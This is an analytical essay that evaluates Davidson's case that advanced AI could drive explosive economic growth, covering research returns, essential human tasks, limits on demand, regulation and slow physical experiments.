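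They also considered what would happen if technology stopped improving altogether, in which case φ would not matter. AI workers and machines could still produce more AI workers and machines. In their model, output grows by more than 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that people save. Using hardware prices at the time and an estimate of how much computation the human brain does, they put the cost at about $15,000. People would then have to save about a fifth of output, which is within the range that Western countries have managed.

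This is a strong reply to the objection about research, because it requires no research once the AI exists. But it assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain and that no fixed input limits production. Also, if an AI worker cost $150,000 instead of $15,000, people would have to save everything they produced for the reply to hold.

### When machines do only the research

Aghion and colleagues also described a case in which machines take over all research and growth still slows down. They called it "search limits". Goods still require human workers, so the equations become

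Y = A × L

dA/dt = A^φ × K

With a fixed number of workers, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, and eventually raises capital and research effort by 1% too. Keeping growth steady requires (1−φ)% more research after each 1% improvement, so growth accelerates only if φ is above zero. If φ is −2.1, research effort rises by 1% instead of the required 3.1%, and each doubling of technology eventually cuts the growth rate by about three quarters.

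Trammell and Korinek similarly found that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not. In one of their examples, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the combined share of inputs that people cannot build more of. Before automation, those inputs are labour and land, with a share of 67%. Afterwards, only land is left, with a share of 5%, so growth is about 13 times as fast.

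That would raise growth from 2% a year to about 27%, even without AI helping with research. With Davidson's more cautious 10% for land, growth would be about 13%. Automating production might therefore bring growth close to 30%, but reaching 30% could still depend on faster research.

Davidson accepted that search limits were possible but gave several reasons to expect explosive growth anyway. He was most convinced by the argument that research AI would probably lead to the automation of production, because working out how to automate a task is itself a kind of research. He also argued that once machines can produce all goods, growth accelerates whatever the value of φ. That is true if production has no fixed input. If land has a 10% share, φ must be above −8, which is a weak restriction. The harder question is whether research can find a way to automate every task that matters.

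Davidson also replies that growth would surge temporarily while machines were taking over research, but this reply is much weaker. Suppose research effort suddenly jumps to a new level and stays there. With φ at −2.1, technology would improve very fast at first, but its growth would fall below 30% a year within about fifteen months. This is true however large the jump is, because a larger jump also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Davidson's definition of explosive growth requires more than ten years above 30%, so research effort would have to keep multiplying rather than jump once.

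The estimate of −2.1 assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress at any given moment. But if researchers duplicate one another's work, a hundredfold increase might speed up progress only tenfold. Past steady growth can't show how much duplication there is, because more duplication combined with a higher φ would have produced the same growth. Trammell and Korinek similarly made the effect of automated research depend on how well many researchers can work in parallel.

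### Chips and software

Davidson's remaining replies concern φ itself. It might rise, for instance if AI helps researchers find promising ideas, and some papers already put it above zero for the whole economy. It is also much higher in the fields that would matter most for building AI workers. Bloom's team found a φ of 0.8 for a measure of computer hardware performance, and data collected by AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu give 0.85 for a measure of machine-learning software performance.

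At 0.8, each doubling of hardware performance increases the research needed to sustain the same rate of progress by only 15%. The increase is 11% for software and 760% for technology in general. If better chips and software make AI workers cheaper to produce, the supply of AI researchers could grow faster and faster, even though research in most other fields has steeply diminishing returns.

The argument can hold even if the useful work of AI systems grows more slowly than chip performance. For the loop to accelerate, a 1% improvement in hardware needs to produce only slightly more than 0.2% more AI research. The loop would still accelerate if making chips ten times better increased the useful work of AI systems by a factor of only 1.6.

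To show how this could affect the rest of the economy, Davidson built a toy model with two kinds of technology. One makes it cheaper to produce AI systems, and the other raises the output of human workers. Half the AI systems work on improving each kind. If φ is above zero for the first kind, the number of AI systems grows ever faster, and the second kind of technology eventually does too, whatever its φ.

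However, ordinary technology and the technology for producing AI systems would improve at very different speeds. With φ at −2.1, doubling ordinary technology eventually takes about 8.6 times as much cumulative research. With φ at 0.8, the same increase in research makes the production of AI systems about 46,000 times more efficient. The toy model puts no limit on such improvements, but real chips and software have limits. If they reached those limits after a few such steps, output per worker would have doubled only a few times. The model shows that steeply diminishing returns elsewhere do not rule out explosive growth, but not that progress in chips and software would be enough to cause it.

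Davidson gave this objection a higher grade in his appendix, which makes some sense because the appendix combines it with search limits. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas is not much of an obstacle if AI can do all the work in both production and research, but it could be a decisive one if AI can do only the research.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

This feedback loop might appear first inside AI companies. If AI did all their research, better software would let the same computers run more AI researchers. With φ at 0.85, software progress would then accelerate, as long as research did not run short of anything else, such as computing power for experiments.

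Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to the news site Decrypt in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind attributed the unusually good results of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

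In November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This work includes designing and debugging new models, adjusting their settings and generating training data, according to Faisal (2026) in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI's help for the faster pace of releases, which included four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. He did not claim that the process runs on its own.

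The two accounts can both be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI might do a great deal of useful research and be a major factor in the gains, yet only keep progress at its old pace. In the equation, a higher X would make up for the growing difficulty of research.

Explosive growth, though, requires the rate to rise. Frequent releases are weak evidence of this, because a company can release models more often without improving them any faster. The steady capability measure is more relevant, and it counts against AI having already started to accelerate its own development by October. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because people were still involved in most code changes and development could go only as fast as they did.

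### What ended the earlier acceleration

Davidson's case that AI could cause explosive growth also depends on why growth stopped accelerating after 1880. He attributed this to the demographic transition. If the real cause was that research became much harder, a new supply of workers might not be enough to restart the acceleration.

There is some evidence that research did become harder. In a 2001 model of very long-run growth, Jones found a φ of 0.5 best fitted the last 10,000 years, far above the −2.1 that Bloom's team found for the twentieth century. Davidson therefore asked whether a fall of that size could have ended the acceleration by itself.

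In Jones's model, for most plausible values of φ, whether growth accelerates depends on whether population responds to output rather than on φ. If a richer economy has more people, growth accelerates at either value of φ, as long as land is not too important. If population instead grows at a steady rate regardless of output, growth is steady for any φ below 1.

With φ at −2.1, growth accelerates only if land's share of output is below about 32%. Kremer's high-end estimate of that share, taken from sharecropping contracts, was one third. In a farming economy, diminishing returns as steep as the twentieth century's might therefore have been just enough to prevent acceleration. But land mattered much less in twentieth-century industrial economies, so they would have met the condition comfortably if their populations had still grown with output.

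Roodman's model gives a more mixed answer. Its research input is output instead of people, so a richer economy does more research even if its population does not respond. Its returns parameter, φ_A, is therefore not directly comparable with φ. Davidson considered three estimates of it:

| Source of the estimate | φ_A | If population rises with output | If population grows independently of output |
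|---|---|---|---|
| Data since 10,000 BCE | 0.2 | Growth accelerates | Growth accelerates |
| Data since 1000 CE | −1.3 | Growth accelerates | Growth is steady |
| Data from Bloom's team | −3 | Growth accelerates | Growth is steady |

If φ_A had stayed at 0.2, growth would have kept accelerating even after families became smaller. Davidson rejected this value for the modern era because growth has not accelerated for 120 years. That inference is reasonable, but it means that steeply diminishing returns to research partly explain why the acceleration ended. In this model, it ended only because population stopped responding to output and research returns were also low. Davidson acknowledged that diminishing returns might have contributed.

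His argument about AI still holds after this correction. In every row of the table, growth accelerates when labour rises with output, and AI workers would make labour rise with output again. In a version of the model with a 10% share for land, φ_A would have to fall below −9 to prevent the acceleration. The argument's weakness is that these results all come from models. No twentieth-century economy had a workforce that grew with output in this way, so nobody could observe whether growth would have accelerated despite such steeply diminishing returns.

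### From theories to 80%

After considering how far to trust these models, Davidson estimated an 80% chance that AI robots would tend to cause explosive growth, leaving aside any bottleneck the models omit.

He began with competing explanations for the steady growth since 1900 and gave about 75% probability to the semi-endogenous one, which relies on population growth. His main reason was that most other theories work only if some parameter has exactly the right value. In economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, for example, φ has to equal 1. With a constant number of researchers, growth would gradually fade if φ were 0.99 and explode if it were 1.01. Robert Solow wrote of a similar model that one would have to believe in "the tooth fairy" to expect such luck.

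A semi-endogenous model requires only that population grow at a roughly constant rate, which is easier to believe. But population growth in the leading countries slowed during the twentieth century while income growth held steady. Davidson pointed to other changes that may have made up the difference. One estimate attributes 58% of American growth since 1950 to the rising share of people in research and another 20% to better education.

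These changes reconcile the theory with the record but make it hard to test, since almost any growth rate can fit if enough other things change. Davidson noted that attempts to choose between growth theories often give conflicting results. He also took seriously a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which new firms spread research more thinly and so keep growth steady. He gave a 20% to 25% chance that some mechanism would keep growth roughly constant until 2100, even as population growth slowed.

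For AI robots, Davidson used the broader category of idea-based theories as a whole and gave it 80%. The main alternative is that growth comes from accumulating machines or skills. He preferred idea-based theories partly because studies that divide growth into its sources attribute most of it to total factor productivity (TFP).

He then adjusted the figure twice. He raised it to 90% because many other models also imply that AI robots would cause explosive growth, including some in which technology improves for reasons the model does not explain. Finally, he lowered it to 80% because models built for an economy that needs human workers might fail in one that does not. Each step contains an assumption that he did not spell out:

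| Step | Estimate after the step | What the arithmetic implies |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on idea-based theories | 80% | If one of these theories is right, AI robots are certain to have this tendency |
| Support from other models | 90% | If none of them is right, the chance is still about 50% |
| Distrust of all models in a new kind of economy | 80% | There is about a one in nine chance that the models fail and the tendency is absent |

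The starting assumption is a little too strong, because an idea-based theory can be right about the past without guaranteeing explosive growth. The condition above shows only that growth would accelerate, not that it would pass 30% before 2100. Still, 9 against 3 is a wide margin, and Erdil and Besiroglu also considered this a fairly strong argument. They advised some caution because good institutions might matter more for growth than the number of researchers. If so, adding billions of AI workers might achieve less than the models imply.

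The increase to 90% is harder to justify. The models share the crucial assumption that machines can replace people throughout production, and many also assume that doubling all the machines and workers doubles output. If either assumption is wrong, many of the models will be wrong together. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among models with different assumptions, which is a reason to increase the allowance for distrust instead of treating each additional model as separate support.

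Davidson made only a small allowance for distrust of these models, although none of them has been tested in an economy where machines can do all the work. The closest test is the period before 1880, when labour also rose with output, but the data for most of that period are too poor to show how growth accelerated. He wrote that most of the remaining 20% represented the possibility that none of the theories suits a fully automated economy, but in his own arithmetic that possibility accounts for only slightly more than half of the 20%.

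How much a larger allowance for model failure lowers the estimate depends on how likely explosive growth would be if the models failed. Suppose the models have a one in three chance of failing. If AI robots would then have no tendency to cause explosive growth, the estimate falls from 80% to 60%. If explosive growth would still have a 50% chance, the estimate falls only to about 77%. An economist who distrusts the models therefore has reason to go below 80%, but to go below 50% they would need to distrust the models very strongly or have a separate reason to expect slow growth.

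## Tasks that stay human and limits on demand

Davidson's 80% estimate is for AI robots, which by definition can do every human job. If a few jobs stay human, rapid progress everywhere else may add little to total output. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, concluded that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Davidson thought it plausible that very impressive AI would fail to cause explosive growth because it could not do a few essential tasks.

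### Why fast-improving sectors shrink

Davidson illustrates the problem with a cheese sandwich. Someone has to make the bread, make the cheese and put them together. If machines speed up the first two steps but a person still does the third by hand, sandwich production can go no faster than that person works. This limit depends on tastes as well as technology. If people were happy to eat bread and cheese separately, output could grow as fast as machines made the ingredients.

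Farming shows the same thing happening to a whole economy. Hundreds of years ago it made up a large share of output, so the economy grew roughly as fast as farming improved. Farms have since become far more productive. People in rich countries generally have plenty of food and value extra food much less, so its price has fallen and farming has shrunk to a small share of the economy. Even large improvements in farming now add little to total growth. Farming's share would not have fallen so far if people had wanted unlimited amounts of food.

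Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. When a sector improves quickly, its products become cheaper and take up less of people's spending. Slow sectors then take up more and pull overall growth down towards their own rate. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites research by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found that uneven innovation across sectors has slowed American productivity growth.

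Like food, computers may be taking a smaller share of spending as they get cheaper. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%. Businesses use far more computing power, but its price has fallen faster than their use has grown.

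Aghion and colleagues describe such an economy with this equation:

Y = A × [β^(1−ρ) × K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here β is the share of tasks that machines do, ρ determines how easily one task can replace another, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1−ρ). If ρ is below zero, the elasticity is below 1 and every task is essential. As people add more machines, K^ρ then shrinks towards zero and output approaches a ceiling that depends on the human tasks.

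### A century of automation at a steady pace

This model can explain why a century of automation has not sped up growth. Each automated task gives machines a larger role in the economy, but the goods they make also become cheaper, which reduces those goods' share of spending. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, people automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, and growth settles at about 2%. Machines eventually do almost everything, yet capital receives only about a third of income because the few remaining human tasks have become so expensive.

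The simulation assumes that machines replace people but never get better. Growth accelerates in another version, where technology also improves by 2% a year and automation proceeds at exactly the pace that keeps capital's share of income constant. To get something closer to recent American history, the economists had to alternate thirty years of automation with thirty years without any. The model therefore shows that automation need not raise the growth rate, but not that essential tasks kept growth steady.

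Jones and Tonetti estimated that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) between then and 2023 would not have happened. On this account, automation has been the main source of growth all along. It kept growth going by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly, and faster growth would have required faster automation.

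To make the estimate, the researchers asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated and when, an approach they call a "heroic measurement." In their main estimate, machine productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

### Removing the last human tasks

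Davidson's simplest reply is that machines may eventually do everything. People may have only a finite set of abilities, including the ability to learn new tasks. Once machines have all of them, they can learn any new job as quickly as a person can. Even before then, AI could put an enormous amount of intellectual work into automating the remaining tasks. He acknowledges that any prediction about whether this will happen is speculative.

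Firms might also reorganise work so that they no longer need the human task. The essential-task model represents this badly, because in it a new task can only reduce output, by adding another possible bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti avoid this by treating inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, first with hand tools, then with an ox and plough, and later with a satellite-guided tractor. The model probably makes work look more rigid than it is, but we can't tell from it by how much.

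Automation could also speed up. In one of Davidson's examples, people automate half of all tasks in the first year, two thirds of the rest in the second and three quarters of what remains in the third. This leaves people with 50%, 17% and then 4% of tasks. The human share never reaches zero, but growth can keep accelerating as long as machines also keep improving.

A rough calculation shows how fast automation would have to be. In the steady-growth simulation, long-run growth is approximately

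x / (1 − σ)

where x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that people automate each year and σ is the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and estimate that x has averaged 1.7% in American business since 1950, which gives growth of about 2.4%. Growth of 30% would require automating about 17% of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly ten times the past rate. The computer industry, which automated unusually quickly, managed 4.2%. Ten years at the required pace would leave only about 16% of today's human tasks to people.

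Even if software could do every job, people would also have to build the machines to do those jobs. Growth therefore cannot stay above s × A − δ, the rate at which reinvested output adds to capital, where s is the share of output reinvested, A is output per unit of capital, and δ is the depreciation rate.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, based on their estimates, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the general historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry did, growth explodes and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once the last human tasks are automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly concluded that growth can't accelerate until the vast majority of human tasks are automated. He pointed out that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which one.

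These dates are unreliable. The paper carries a warning that its numbers may change. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quoted figures from an earlier draft, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even the fastest scenario, with growth of 13% by 2040, is too slow. Its author expects at least 30% by then, because automation will come earlier than the economists assume. So someone can accept that human tasks limit growth and still expect an explosion well before 2100.

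### How long a boom could last

Davidson argued that even if some tasks stay human for good, growth could still surge before they become a serious limit. For example, if the number of human carers ultimately limits the economy, rapid growth in everything else can still make the whole economy grow explosively while people spend little on care. The boom ends once care takes up a large share of spending. Peak growth depends on how quickly people automate the other tasks and build the machines, how important care is, and how well carers do their work to begin with.

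A simple illustration shows how much room there is for such a boom. Suppose the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, and human tasks account for 10% of spending at the start. Total output is then

Y = 1 / (0.9/M + 0.1/H)

where M is the output of the automated tasks and H is the output of the human ones. Both start at 1. If H never changes, the result is:

| Output of automated tasks | Total output | Share of spending on human tasks |
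|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100% |

Total output can rise at most tenfold, so this boom would not qualify as explosive growth under Davidson's ten-year rule, which implies that output rises at least 13.8-fold (1.3^10). At 30% a year, output would reach the tenfold limit in less than nine years. If the automated tasks grew at a constant rate, however fast, total growth would stay above 30% for only about four years.

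Two assumptions make a large difference to the ceiling. One is the elasticity. The other is that human tasks produce no more than before, even though automation has put most workers out of their old jobs. If labour earns 60% of income at the start and the human tasks employ a sixth of all workers, moving everyone else into those tasks could raise their output sixfold. With the same 10% starting share, the ceilings are:

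| Elasticity between tasks | Ceiling if human output stays the same | Ceiling if human output rises sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 60 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 6,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because most studies put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, and the elasticity between individual tasks should be lower. At 0.3, a qualifying boom would be possible only if nearly every displaced worker moved into the human tasks and did them equally well. Davidson thought this unrealistic, since a former accountant might learn to look after children but is unlikely to become a professional footballer. His reply about a temporary surge is therefore weak if the elasticity is as low as 0.3, but quite strong if it is nearer 0.75.

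The same mathematics raises a problem for Davidson's virtual worker, which does only remote work. Jones and Tonetti assumed that cognitive work makes up half of all labour and a third of the economy, and calculated how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at all of it. The gain would be only 18% at an elasticity of 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and about 240% at 0.75. If machines became infinitely productive only at software, which is about 2% of the economy, output would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5.

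They held everything else constant, so displaced office workers do not take physical jobs, and unlimited research does not improve technology elsewhere. The true gains would surely be larger, but the figures show how much depends on Davidson's assumption that a virtual worker would quickly lead to capable robots. If AI did only remote work, and that work did not improve physical production, it could not even double output at an elasticity of 0.5.

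### When customers want a person

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades. Some of these, such as rewiring a renovated building, are hard for machines, though better robots could eventually do them. But some customers may want a human however good the robots are, and Davidson gives carers, athletes and priests as examples. Trammell and Korinek mention similar predictions about childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, and add that people may want humans to oversee AI and have the final say on its values.

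Davidson did not expect this preference to prevent explosive growth by itself, because not everyone would share it. If just one group did not mind whether a person or a machine did the work, its economy could grow explosively and eventually make up most of the world economy.

This is possible, but it would be demanding for the group. Suppose it starts with 1% of world output and grows by 40% a year while everyone else grows by 2%. World growth would pass 30% after about 18 years. After another ten years above that rate, the group would be producing more than 10,000 times as much as at the start. Its members would have to accept machines even in roles such as priest, keep finding uses for ever larger quantities of machine-made goods, and have the land and energy to make them. A state or company that wanted to expand as fast as possible seems a likelier candidate than a community of consumers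 who are unusually willing to let machines replace people.

Davidson's other reply relies on that sort of ambition. In the essential-task model, the share of spending that goes to automated goods eventually approaches zero. But those goods would include weapons and the means of controlling resources, and he doubted that everyone would stop competing for power. If people kept spending a large enough constant share of output on automated tasks, growth could become explosive.

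That proviso matters because, in the model from the previous section, growth accelerates only if machines' share of production is above 70%, even if they account for 90% of research. Rivalry between states might preserve a large arms industry without bringing automated spending near that level.

A lasting demand for human work need not limit growth. Trammell and Korinek point out that total spending on horses and sailboats has not fallen close to zero, even though cars and motorboats took over most of their uses. The supply of horses does not limit the economy. Human priests and athletes would limit growth only if people spent most of their growing incomes on them, and Trammell and Korinek say that economic theory cannot predict what such services will cost relative to everything else.

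### Ceilings on productivity

Even if machines do every task, physical limits could stop them from getting better at an essential one. Davidson calls this the "Baumol tasks" objection and takes it from Aghion's team. If each task has its own productivity, a hard limit on the productivity of any essential task eventually caps TFP for the whole economy.

He replied that output could keep growing after technology stopped improving, because machines could still build more machines. Growth would continue at

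s × A_max − δ

where A_max is the highest output per unit of capital that physics allows. In the earlier example, where people reinvested a quarter of output, growth of 30% required a value of 1.4. If the ceiling is only half as high, growth is 12.5%, and people would have to reinvest half of everything they produce to get it to 30%. The reply is correct for a high enough ceiling, but nobody knows how high it is.

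Davidson also thought the ceiling might be far off. The economy contains so many tasks that, if hard limits were common, at least one essential task should have reached its limit by now and stopped TFP from growing. Instead, people have kept improving or replacing such tasks.

That record comes from an economy growing at about 2% a year, which tests such limits very slowly. At that rate, an economy would take more than 230 years to use up a hundredfold margin for improvement, compared with less than 18 years at 30%. An economy growing at 30% would match all the growth in income per person since 1900 in about nine years, so it would have much less time to find replacements for any task that reached its limit. The absence of ceilings so far is good evidence that 30% growth could begin, but weaker evidence that it could last more than a decade.

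### Whether people would want that much more

Farming declined as a share of the economy because people had enough food, but they spent their money on other things instead. A broader objection is that people might one day have enough of everything machines can make. Davidson did not discuss this separately, but he came closest to answering it when he remarked that individuals can adjust to 30% annual increases in wealth "and want more".

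The remark is true of many people who become rich, but their experience is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone did. Someone whose wealth grows by 30% a year can buy more of other people's time, or a house in a place where few others can afford to live. If everyone's income grows at that rate, the supply of human hours and of houses with the best views doesn't grow with it, so the extra output has to be things that machines can supply.

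For the first several years this may not matter much. Most of the world is far poorer than the United States, so a large part of a fourteenfold rise in output could go into giving people elsewhere things that Americans already have. People could also reinvest much of the output instead of consuming it, and new machines count towards GWP as food and holidays do.

Trammell and Korinek offer a more general reply, which concerns saving. In the standard theory they use, investors choose between consuming now and consuming more later, and consumption per person grows at approximately

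(r − d) / e

Here r is the return on investment, d is people's impatience, and e measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. With impatience of 2%, consumption grows by 30% a year if the return is 32% and e is 1. The same growth requires a return of 62% if e is 2, and about 300% if e is 10. In a fully automated economy with steadily improving technology, the return keeps rising and eventually passes any such figure. So as long as e stays below some fixed limit, people will not cut their saving fast enough to stop growth from accelerating.

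The exception is when e itself rises quickly enough as people become richer. People would then be so satisfied with what they had that hardly any return could persuade them to wait for more, which is a precise version of the demand objection. Demand for food seems to behave somewhat like this, but people have always found something else to buy. Nobody knows whether consumption as a whole would behave like demand for food at fourteen times today's income, because no society has been that rich.

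Davidson's report therefore answers the demand objection only in part. It discusses at length the possibility that spending will shift towards human services, and its replies are reasonable if machines can do nearly everything and tasks replace one another fairly easily. It says almost nothing about people wanting less in total. Davidson gives neither form of the objection its own probability. The 80% cannot properly include them, since it assumes that AI robots do every job, and the growth models behind it assume that people will want the output. Only his allowance for unanticipated bottlenecks can cover them, and it also has to cover regulation, scarce materials and slow experiments.

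## Regulation, physical experiments and other bottlenecks

Davidson ranked unanticipated bottlenecks, the limits that his growth models leave out, among the strongest objections, although he spent very little time on them. The main text of Davidson's study lists these examples:

- regulation of how people use AI
- the extraction and transport of important materials
- physical experiments, which technological and social progress both need
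- delays while people adjust to new technologies and social changes
- limits to how advanced technology can become
- limits to how quickly complex systems can grow
- other limits that nobody has anticipated

The blog post from Open Philanthropy adds that people might choose to grow slowly and sustainably, even if AI made much faster growth possible.

The list mixes obstacles that people create with obstacles that nature creates. A parliament can repeal a rule, but it can't make cells divide faster. Davidson nevertheless answered the whole list at once, with five short replies:

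- The rewards for removing bottlenecks would be huge, and it would be enough for one country to remove them.
- Large economies have already grown by 10% a year, and 30% is only three times as fast.
- People run businesses that grow by 30% a year, and individuals can adjust to their wealth growing that fast.
- AI workers could run much faster than human workers.
- Some biological populations grow far faster than 30% a year.

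### How rules slow growth

Governments can slow AI by limiting the training of new models, requiring approval before a company releases one, or restricting what people may use it for. They can also withhold permission for the data centres, power stations and factories that a larger economy needs.

A one-time delay matters much less than one that recurs with every advance. If a government imposes a five-year delay on the first AI capable of replacing remote workers, growth starts to accelerate five years later and can then follow the same path. The delay would prevent explosive growth before 2100 only if the AI arrived very late in the century.

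Suppose the government holds every new model for a 90-day review, and developers can't start on the next one until the review ends. If a new model would otherwise take a year, the review slows progress by about a fifth. If it would otherwise take 90 days, the review halves the pace. A fixed waiting period slows progress proportionally more as technology speeds up, so a rule that has little effect at 2% growth could have a large effect at 30%.

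More AI workers could shorten some of the wait by writing the application, running the tests and answering the regulator's questions within hours, and the regulator could use AI to check the answers. Replacing the person who decides would be harder. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that some decisions need a person or institution that others can hold responsible. Present AI systems can't fill that role, because misusing their authority has no consequences for their own future.

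The economist Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2017 paper on essential tasks with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, raised a related problem in his review of Davidson's study, *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*. He expected the owners of old equipment, and workers whose skills were about to become worthless, to try to block new technology. Davidson replied that where regulation stopped AI from replacing professionals, AI might still do most of the work while qualified people gave legal sign-off. Benjamin Jones answered that doctors, lawyers and unionised government employees would resist losing their jobs, and that if AI still needed them for part of the work, that part would become the bottleneck.

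Simple arithmetic supports both of them. Suppose a doctor now spends twenty minutes on each patient and would need only two to approve an AI system's decision. Each doctor could then treat ten times as many patients. But ten years of 30% growth multiplies output almost fourteenfold, so even this gain would be too small if medicine had to keep up with the rest of the economy. Regulators would eventually have to let doctors approve decisions in batches, or stop requiring a doctor's approval.

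Rules about physical projects may be harder to work around, because a quick signature isn't enough to get a power line built. In *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, Eli Dourado blames broad economic stagnation on large industries, such as health, where computers and the internet did not remove the biggest bottlenecks. He expects AI to have the same trouble unless people reform land-use rules, remove obstacles to energy and transport projects, and make clinical trials cheaper.

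That history counts against Davidson's reply about incentives, since rich countries have tolerated expensive rules for decades. It is weaker evidence about a future in which the same rules would cost a country most of its potential income within ten years.

### Whether one willing country is enough

World growth is the average of each country's growth, weighted by the size of its economy. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a group that accepts machines in every role, that one country grows by 40% a year and the rest of the world by 2%. World growth passes 30% once that country produces about 74% of world output. A country that starts with a quarter of world output would reach that share in about seven years. One that starts with a thousandth would take about 25 years, during which its economy would grow to about 4,500 times its original size.

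The permissive country also has to grow noticeably faster than 30%. If it grew at exactly 30%, the world average would approach 30% but never reach it. Davidson's reply works best if the country is already large, or if others copy it once they see the results. In his exchange with Benjamin Jones, he expected that either other regions would follow or the first would come to dominate world output. He accepted that political resistance could still cause a significant delay.

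Jones thought that Davidson underestimated how often politics gets in the way. Most people live in countries that have not managed to adopt existing technologies, and their consumption is 5 to 20 times lower, or in some cases 100 times lower, than in the leading economies. The reward for removing the political obstacles is already huge, but it has not been enough to get them removed.

This shows that incentives often fail, but Davidson needs them to succeed only once. There are many countries, and some have changed their policies and grown very quickly. A willing government must also have the AI, the chips to run it, and access to energy and materials, which is the harder part. A small country might depend on other countries for all of these, and those countries could refuse to sell.

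Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. They cite England's attempts to keep its industrial technology to itself. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but between the 1780s and the 1840s people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers.

Advanced AI might be easier to control at first, because it needs large data centres that are difficult to hide. Control would become harder as better software and cheaper chips reduced the equipment needed. An agreement among the few countries able to build such AI could therefore delay explosive growth, but maintaining the agreement until 2100 would probably require increasingly intrusive surveillance. The argument that one willing country is enough for explosive growth is a good response to concerns about ordinary national regulation, but it is much weaker if all the major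 powers agree to restrict AI.

### Experiments that take time

Physical experiments would still take time if the rules were relaxed. Researchers have to decide what to test, prepare the samples and equipment, wait for the result and analyse it before they choose the next test. AI could make the decisions and analyse the results very quickly, but the preparation and waiting would still cause delays.

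Mathematics shows how fast research can go without physical experiments. DeBardeleben describes a problem in which people look for the largest possible network, given limits on how many links each point may have and how many steps may separate any two points. A computer can propose a network and check it at once. A public table tracks the records for 126 versions of the problem, and between 1 January and 7 October 2026, people replaced records 192 times, in 80 of those versions. The burst coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted methods, though this doesn't prove that AI caused it.

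For other research, the gain depends on how much of the time goes on waiting:

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

Here w is the share of a project's time spent waiting for physical processes, and k is how many times faster AI does everything else. Programmers use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it.

| Share of time spent waiting | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
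|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 3.9 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Waiting time limits the force of Davidson's reply that AI workers could run much faster than people. If a quarter of a project's time is spent waiting, AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as people finishes it only about four times as fast. For a project to go ten times as fast, waiting could take up no more than a tenth of its original time.

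The table assumes that AI carries out the same experiments as people would, one after another. A richer economy could build more laboratories and run many tests at once, but this doesn't help when each test depends on the result of the last, so ten rounds of a month each would still take ten months. AI could reduce the number of rounds by choosing more informative tests, or by using simulations to reject poor candidates before physical testing.

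DeBardeleben thinks simulations and automated laboratories will help, but unevenly. A simulation needs measurements to show where people can trust it. Automated laboratories work best when researchers can standardise the samples, methods and instruments, and they do less for fieldwork, rare observations or experiments at large facilities. Benjamin Jones gives an extreme case in which AI needs a bigger Large Hadron Collider to choose between its theories, so more theorists would not help until somebody had built the collider.

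Drug trials take time because of both biology and regulation. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. If such a trial took three years, an economy growing by 30% a year would more than double before the results arrived.

In an earlier Insilico Medicine trial, patients on a daily 60 mg dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks of treatment. Faster computers could have sped up the analysis, but the trial would still have needed 12 weeks of treatment.

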